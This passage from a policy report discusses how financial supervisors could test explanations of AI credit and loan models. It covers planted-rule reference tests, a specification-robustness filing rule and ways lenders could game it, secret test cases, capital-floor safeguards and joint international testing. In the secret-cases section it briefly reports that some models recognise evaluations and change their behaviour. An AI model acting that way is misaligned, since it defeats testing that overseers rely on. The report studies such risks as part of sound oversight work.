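A lender that does well on reference models might still do badly on its own. Orgad and colleagues warn that findings from simplified tasks may not carry over to realistic ones, and the interpretability tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested could help find planted behaviours without improving predictions about natural ones. A high mark is therefore weak evidence of how well a lender would do on its own models. A low mark is more informative, because a lender that can't find a rule planted in a small model is unlikely to find a subtler one in a large model.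 The exercise would be better at catching poor methods than at ranking good ones, and the organiser would need to plant new rules each year so that lenders couldn't learn the answers.

### Filing only what survives a change of method

For a model without a known answer, the supervisor could at least reject explanations that depend heavily on the analyst's choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, the study that ran 15,840 specifications on one small language model, proposes a rule for this:

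1. The firm lists all the choices that a competent analyst could defend, with a published source for each.
2. It publishes the code that turns each result into a statement for the regulator (the claim map). A language model can't do this job, because its own variation would add to the disagreement.
3. It runs every combination and calculates π*, the modal share of the most common statement.
4. It files that statement only if π* ≥ 1 − α, where α is the share of disagreement that the regulator will tolerate.
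5. It reports the modal share, the flip rate and how many specifications it had to discard.

The most common statement in the study had a modal share of 0.411, or 3,107 of the 7,561 usable specifications. That is far too low at any of the three tolerances Mahale considered:

| Tolerated disagreement (α) | Required modal share | Specifications that would have to agree | Specifications that did |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
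| 0.05 | 0.95 | 7,183 | 3,107 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 6,805 | 3,107 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 6,049 | 3,107 |

A regulator would have to tolerate 59% disagreement before the firm could file the statement. Simplifying the statement doesn't help enough. The simplest version, which Mahale wrote for a person affected by a decision, had only two possible answers, and the more common one still appeared only 72.9% of the time. These figures leave out the specifications that gave no usable result. Only 20% of all 15,840 specifications produced the leading statement.

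The rule is attractive because the regulator doesn't have to decide which method is right, but someone still has to decide which methods are defensible, and a firm can exploit that choice. Suppose a lender lists ten specifications, and four of them name income as the main reason for a refusal. It then adds 20 versions of those four that differ only in their random seed. The modal share rises from 4/10 to 24/30, and the statement passes at α = 0.20. To prevent this, the regulator could write the list itself or give each method the same weight however many versions of it the firm runs.

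A firm could also pass by making a vague statement, such as that a refusal "depended on the applicant's finances", because every method would support it. Declaring only very large circuits would also let a firm pass, since these all produced the same statement in Mahale's experiment.

The rule can also approve a false explanation and reject a true one. In the invented exercise above, five of the six lenders attributed a refusal to income when the missed payment had caused it. If the six lenders' methods were the declared specifications, income would have a modal share of 0.83 and pass at α = 0.20. The regulator could reduce this risk by first testing the methods on reference models and excluding those that miss planted rules. The modal share would then measure agreement only among methods that had found a known answer at least once.

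Computing time is probably a minor problem for a loan model, which a bank can run thousands of times in a few minutes, but it would be a bigger one for a large language model. The evidence so far comes from a single small model, so it is too early to say which value of α would be reasonable.

### Tests on undisclosed cases

Under the first three designs, a lender knows roughly what the test will involve before it files anything. An examiner could instead collect the explanations first, use them to predict how the model will treat a new set of applicants, and then run the model to check the predictions. This would produce a success rate and a list of misleading explanations.

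Such tests would take control away from the firm. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI systems still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. The federation, a US policy organisation, wants an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Keeping the test cases private also makes the results more reliable. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, recommends this to reduce the chance that a model has seen the questions in training.

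The examiner needs enough cases to find rare failures. If 5% of a lender's explanations are misleading, the chance that a random sample contains none of them is:

0.95^n, where n is the number of explanations tested

If one explanation in 20 is misleading, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of missing the problem, and a sample of 100 has a 0.6% chance. But if only one in 200 is misleading, a sample of 100 would miss the problem 61% of the time. An examiner who suspects discrimination should therefore concentrate on the applicants most likely to reveal it, such as pairs who differ only in their postcode.

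Who runs the tests also matters. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, asks developers of the most advanced AI to admit outside evaluators whose pay doesn't depend on their findings and who have no other significant business with the company. It also asks developers to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. The same conditions would suit banks, and published disagreements would give foreign supervisors some idea of how much a result depended on the evaluator.

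The examiner can publish the method and the marking rules, keep only the current test cases secret, and release those cases once they are no longer in use. This would meet most of the objection a bank could fairly raise, that it can't challenge a test it isn't allowed to see. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports a similar recommendation from Canada's AI safety institute, that evaluators be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive data that people could misuse or that could end up in a model's training.

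The US government has been much more secretive. In August, the White House announced that it had completed a framework for testing advanced models, but it disclosed neither the document nor the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Without knowing the metrics, a foreign supervisor couldn't compare its own results with scores from the US framework.

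Secret cases are also less useful if the model can recognise a test. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes that some models can now distinguish evaluation from normal use and change their behaviour. An ordinary credit-scoring network cannot do this, although its owner could send the examiner's cases to a different version. A language model that reviews loan documents might itself recognise an artificial application. The examiner could reduce both risks by mixing test cases with real applications.

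If two countries use different secret cases, their success rates won't be comparable, because one set may be harder. The examiners could share a small group of cases, as different versions of a school exam sometimes share questions. If a lender's explanations led to correct predictions 85% of the time on the shared cases in both countries, but 90% and 75% on the rest, a difference in difficulty would be a likely reason for the gap.

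### Safeguards that don't depend on an explanation

Supervisors could also allow a bank to use a model it can't fully explain, and limit the possible harm in other ways. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest this for complex models that clearly and significantly outperform simpler ones, which the bank could demonstrate by comparing them in a variety of scenarios. The supervisor would consider how risky the model's use was, and would grant an exemption only if the model fell just slightly short of the explainability standard. These are the researchers' own proposals, not BIS policy.

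The safeguards they suggest would give supervisors other things to compare:

| Safeguard | What supervisors could compare | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on which risks and loans the model can cover | Share of lending that depends on the model | Harm within the permitted uses |
| Frequent stability and repeatability tests, some by third parties | How often similar or identical inputs give consistent outputs | A model that is consistently wrong |
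| Automatic cut-offs for extreme situations | When and how often the bank had to stop the model | Gradual deterioration |
| A stricter output floor for AI capital models | Required capital | Unfair treatment of individual applicants |

Repeatability tests are more useful for some models than for others. A typical scoring network gives the same answer every time it receives the same application, so it would pass easily. A language model chooses each word partly at random, so it might recommend refusal in 93 of 100 identical runs. Either model could still discriminate whatever its result, and one that always refused people from one neighbourhood would be perfectly repeatable.

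The stricter floor would apply to capital requirements that banks calculate with AI models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't suggest a figure. Suppose the supervisor sets it at 85% of the standardised amount for the loans that the AI model covers, and keeps the usual floor of 72.5% for the bank's total. Two invented banks use the same AI model for the same loans:

| Risk-weighted assets | Bank X | Bank Y |
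|---|---:|---:|
| All loans, standardised rules | 100 | 100 |
| AI-modelled loans, standardised rules | 40 | 40 |
| AI-modelled loans, bank's model | 20 | 20 |
| Other loans, bank's models | 35 | 55 |
| **Total with the usual floor** | **72.5** | **75** |
| **Total with both floors** | **72.5** | **89** |

The stricter floor raises the figure for the AI-modelled loans from 20 to 34. This makes no difference to Bank X, because its new total of 69 is still below the usual floor, but Bank Y's minimum capital rises from 6.0 to 7.1. The same rule therefore gives only Bank Y a reason to replace the AI model or explain it better. The supervisor would also need a clear definition of an AI model, because banks could otherwise avoid the stricter floor by describing theirs as traditional statistics.

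Consumer groups might object that this lets banks hold extra capital instead of explaining their decisions. The capital protects depositors if the model is wrong, but it doesn't help a refused applicant understand the refusal. The exemption should therefore cover only what the bank owes its supervisor, and customers should keep their right to reasons. This separation is difficult because supervisors expect banks to use the same risk estimates for capital and for lending decisions, so a bank might be exempt from fully explaining a model in its capital file but still have to explain the same model's output in a refusal letter.

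### Joint testing and mutual recognition

A bank that operates in several countries would save the most if each supervisor accepted the others' tests. To do that safely, supervisors first need to know whether they would all get the same result from the same model.

The network behind the NAAIMES guidance has some evidence on this. It has ten members, including the EU, the UK, the United States and Japan. In its first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same language model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same public questions. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results:

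| Institute | School maths problems (final result) | Reading comprehension |
|---|---:|---:|
| Singapore | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |

Singapore's first result for the maths problems was 89.9%. The three institutes shared their code and records and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and extracted the final answers differently. Correcting these differences reduced the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 6.5 percentage points to 1.6. Even the smaller gap could matter to a regulator, because with a pass mark of 95% the model would have passed in Singapore and the United States but failed in the UK.

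The gap in reading comprehension arose instead because the American team gave the model more detailed instructions and asked it to reason step by step, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. None of them had made a mistake, but the American team came closer to measuring the best the model could do. Singapore AISI reports that the institutes discussed registering their methods before a test, which would reveal such differences early.

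The third exercise controlled the settings more carefully. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two models on cybersecurity tasks, starting from a common baseline and changing one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most, while changing the instructions or removing individual tools had no significant effect on success. The models also solved some tasks on one attempt and failed them on another. On the easier benchmark, this happened with 57% of the tasks for one model and 49% for the other. Two supervisors who used the same method but ran each test only once could therefore easily reach different conclusions.

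These exercises measured what models can do and how safely they behave, and the members are mostly AI institutes with no responsibility for banks, so the results don't show how far financial supervisors would disagree about explanations. The exercises do suggest that supervisors could begin by testing one shared model, exchanging code and records, and repeating each test several times before accepting one another's results. NAAIMES also recommends always marking answers in the same way, but letting testers vary the prompts and settings when the purpose requires it. For explanations, that would mean common marking rules without forcing every bank to use SHAP.

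The supervisors wouldn't have to agree on a pass mark. Suppose a British examiner finds that a bank's explanations lead to correct predictions 88% of the time. Canada and Singapore could both accept that figure, with Canada requiring 85% and Singapore 90%. The bank would pass in Canada and fail in Singapore, but the difference would clearly be due to the thresholds. The NAAIMES guidance fits this approach because it covers how to run a test but not how to interpret the result.

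Mutual recognition could encourage banks to choose the most lenient examiner. The supervisors could discourage this by retesting a random selection of models each year and refusing to accept results from an examiner whose scores were regularly too high. Some local testing would still be necessary. A bank may use the same code in Toronto and London, but its applicants will differ, and explanations that are reliable for one group may mislead the other.
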